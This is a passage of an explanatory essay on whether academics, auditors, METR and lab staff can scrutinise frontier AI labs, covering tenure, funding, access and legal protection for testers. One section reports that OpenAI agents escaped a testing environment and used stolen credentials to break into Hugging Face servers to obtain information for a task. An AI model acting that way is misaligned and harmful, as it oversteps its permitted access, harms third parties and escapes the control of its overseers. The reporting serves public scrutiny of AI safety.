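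An audit firm could therefore hire the engineer for her eight years of safety work. Her finances might be more of a problem. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. If her old employer paid her partly in shares, she might have to sell them or stay off its audit.

Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which a PhD in computer science doesn't teach.

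Auditors will see more than most academics do. The developer must show them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though it can stop them from copying documents or taking notes. It must then publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditors' report within 30 days. But the auditors' job is to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own safety framework. Somebody else has to judge whether the framework is any good, and a professor might be well placed to do that.

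### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

According to ABC News, the agents broke in to get information they needed for a task. METR released a detailed report on the incident in late August.

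METR described an embarrassing failure in detail within about two months, which is good evidence that serious scrutiny can come from outside universities. A university group might have found that pace difficult, particularly if doctoral students with theses to finish were doing the work.

But METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access, and a tenured professor would have needed the same permission. OpenAI could also choose a different investigator next time, or none, and METR must know this when it decides how to word its criticism. There is no sign that METR softened this report, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

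Some evaluators may be getting closer to the labs' daily work. *AI #195* (Zvi, November 2026) mentions OpenAI's "new somewhat embedded evaluators". Evaluators who work alongside a lab's staff can notice problems sooner than those who arrive after an incident, but they also have more to lose if the lab withdraws their access.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A lab's own safety researchers know far more about its models than outsiders do, but the lab can fire them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

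The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage former colleagues from speaking openly.

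OpenAI gave a different account the next day. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say what they had shared or which policies they had broken.

Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing the material. A company has legitimate reasons to protect some information, since details of its models could help competitors or attackers. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the case shows how much control a lab has over its staff. OpenAI wrote the policies, investigated the alleged breach and decided on the punishment.

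Whistleblower laws protect some of these employees. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois law will protect staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations or serious dangers to the authorities. METR is a nonprofit, so the law might not cover an employee who shared information only with METR.

Labs can also restrict what their researchers publish without firing anyone. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 after more than six years, said the company had increasingly limited what he could say in published research. He also thought people often dismissed warnings about AI as hype when they came from industry. A PhD doesn't solve either problem for someone who stays at a lab.

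### What tenure protects

An American university can normally dismiss a tenured professor only for serious cause, such as misconduct, or because of severe financial trouble. It usually has to make its case in a formal process that includes other professors. If a tenured professor publishes a result that embarrasses OpenAI, the company can complain to her dean, but she is unlikely to lose her job. She can also publish without her employer's permission, which a lab's researchers usually need.

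The other people who scrutinise labs have less protection. METR could dismiss a researcher whose public comments put its access at risk. An audit firm has to consider whether the lab will renew its contract. Staff at a government institute may need approval before they speak, and a new minister could change the institute's priorities. Many of these employers may be willing to annoy a lab, but their staff depend on that willingness.

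However, someone who starts a computing PhD in autumn 2027 and goes straight into an assistant professorship will probably not face a tenure review until around 2039, more than a decade after Illinois starts requiring annual audits. People who need to criticise the labs in the next few years will have to rely on the protection they already have.

Tenure also protects only the head of the group. A doctoral student who tests a lab's model may hope to work for that lab after graduating, and a postdoc on a one-year contract may need a job there soon. The professor might be cautious too, because a public quarrel with the lab could make it harder for her students to find work.

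A professor who takes leave to work at a lab keeps the university post but gives up much of the independence. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* describes several academics who have done this, and notes that the companies that hire them gain some of the authority of an outside expert. One joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI, and Anthropic said he was serving as an independent expert. The EU's panel would not have accepted him while he worked at Anthropic.

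A lab that gives a professor special access can withdraw it later, and may require her to sign a confidentiality agreement before granting it. If she criticises the lab, her university will still employ her, but she may have nothing new to study.

### Money from the labs

Academic safety research also depends partly on money from the companies it might criticise. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the £27 million fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026). Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the fund, as do public bodies and philanthropies.

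Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the company contributed to the fund because no organisation could solve the hardest problems alone and the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". The fund's structure supports that independence to some extent. Applicants deal with the UK AI Security Institute, which shortlists projects, so a professor who criticises OpenAI doesn't have to ask OpenAI for her next grant.

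The separation isn't complete. An expert advisory board leads the project, according to the government press release, which names seven members. One, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Most of the others are academics, and one heads a safety nonprofit, so neither company could control the advisory board. But a professor who wanted to investigate OpenAI's safety record might still hesitate to submit the idea to the project.

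The best evidence that company money can affect findings comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by funding source. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were about a third more likely to reach conclusions favourable to the product than studies with other funding. The comparison with AI safety is loose because drug companies fund trials of their own products, whereas the Alignment Project funds alignment research in general.

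Nobody seems to have done a similar comparison for AI safety papers. University partnerships with technology companies go well beyond safety grants. Daily Bruin's *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), a student's opinion column, mentions a $125 million semiconductor hub at UCLA whose partners include Meta. The column urges researchers to consider the harms of their work but gives no example of a company changing a result.

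Grant money could weaken scrutiny of the labs without biasing any finding. A professor who expects to apply for another alignment grant has a reason to work on methods that make models safer, and less reason to spend a year checking whether a lab's published claims are true. Both kinds of research may be honest and useful, but only the second scrutinizes the labs, and it has fewer obvious donors.

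Raising pay to keep AI researchers at universities might increase the dependence. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* warns rich institutions against competing on pay using money from the same billionaires who back big technology companies.

Dropping the PhD requirement wouldn't make academics less dependent on the labs for money. An engineer who left a lab to become a professor would apply to many of the same funders as her colleagues, and might be more tempted than they are to ask her old employer for help.

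### When academics leave for the labs

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Lawfare, 2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas make the case for staying in academia. They argue that universities are losing professors and students to the labs, and that society may be left with too few people who know enough to govern the technology. They call the concentration of knowledge inside the companies the "Silicon Tower".

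Chandar and Frazier's argument is partly about what people outside the labs can learn. Lab researchers use models that are months ahead of those available to the public. Chandar and Frazier also cite OpenAI figures showing that its median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. A legislator who wants to understand what such systems can do may find that most of the people with direct experience work for the companies she is trying to regulate.

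The argument is convincing about knowledge but less convincing about the number of people leaving, since few departing computing professors take jobs outside academia. Even a small number of losses could matter if they include the few professors who understand frontier models well. The EU still found 60 experts for its panel, most of them academics, though it's hard to say how many could judge the newest systems.

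Universities could respond to a loss of expertise by hiring people from the labs, but the PhD requirement makes this harder. A professor who spent three years at Anthropic can apply to return because she already has a doctorate, while an engineer who spent eight years there without one mostly can't apply, even if she knows more about how the company tests its models.

If a researcher left a frontier lab for a university, her knowledge would soon be out of date because newer models would replace the ones she worked on. She would probably still owe the lab confidentiality. She could help a government decide what to ask a lab, but she might not be able to answer those questions herself.

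### Access to models

Lack of access hinders testing more than a shortage of professors does. Nobody outside a lab can test its unreleased models without the lab's help, and this gap in access may widen. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, relays an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. According to the report, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most capable internal models, and some of the debate is about keeping future models for internal use only.

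If the labs did that, outsiders would know least about the most dangerous models. Even if a university doubled its number of safety professors, they would all be testing older systems. They could still experiment on models with downloadable weights, but a result from a weaker model may not hold for a stronger one.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both ran programmes that gave outside researchers free credits for using their models, and neither required applicants to have a PhD. The credits made testing cheaper, but they generally covered models that customers could already use. The companies also chose who received them, so a researcher planning a hostile test might prefer foundation funding.

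### Legal protection for testers

Safety researchers often try to make a model break its rules, which a company's terms of service may forbid. A researcher who does this in good faith could lose her account or, at worst, be sued. Some researchers probably never run these tests, or keep quiet about the results.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers set up programmes for reporting a wide range of flaws, with legal protection for researchers who follow the rules. Many software companies already do something similar for people who find security bugs. The paper also proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for passing reports to every developer whose model might have the same problem.

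This kind of protection should depend on how a person tests a model, not on their qualifications. An undergraduate who finds a serious flaw and reports it responsibly has done as much for safety as a professor who does the same. If a developer protected only university staff, the PhD requirement would start to matter for testing in a way it doesn't now.

A university post gives a tester some help in the meantime. A professor can ask her university's lawyers whether a test is too risky, and a company might hesitate to sue a university. A researcher working alone has to pay for her own lawyer. The DSA offers limited help in Europe, where the ruling against X confirms that a platform can't use a contract to stop eligible researchers from scraping public data.

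### Computing power

Parekh also gives the example of a 36-hour research run inside a lab, which might use 31 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At the highest list prices, these would cost about $1,250. A subscriber paying $200 a month could use only about three million tokens in the same time.

A university group with a grant could afford to repeat one such run. A hundred runs would cost $125,000, which is a lot for a professor and very little for a frontier lab. So money limits how thoroughly academics can test a released model more than whether they can test it. Training a large model from scratch to see how a dangerous behaviour first appears costs far more.

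### How much difference the PhD requirement makes

In the earlier model of academic growth, if universities hired one engineer a year without displacing anyone, the field would have about 13% more safety professors after ten years. As a rough comparison, if one lab gave 20 of today's 60 groups legal protection and secure access to its strongest unreleased model, a third of the field could study a model that none of them can study now, as soon as the lab signed the agreements.

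The numbers are only illustrative, and the two changes would reinforce each other. More professors would make better use of wider access, and some of their students would become auditors or join METR. But over the next few years, access and legal protection would probably help scrutiny of the labs much more than changing the rules for professors.

The PhD requirement does most harm by keeping many engineers who have worked at the labs out of tenured jobs, where they could write about the companies without fear of dismissal. These engineers know how the labs run safety tests and where they might be tempted to cut corners. Tenured professors have seldom watched a lab prepare a model for release. The few people who have both tenure and inside knowledge mostly earned a PhD before they joined a company.

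After a dispute like the one at OpenAI, a safety researcher with a PhD could look for a professorship and might have tenure some years later. A colleague who had done the same work without a PhD could go to another lab, a nonprofit, an audit firm or a government institute. She might do excellent work at any of these, but she would depend on each employer to tolerate what she published.
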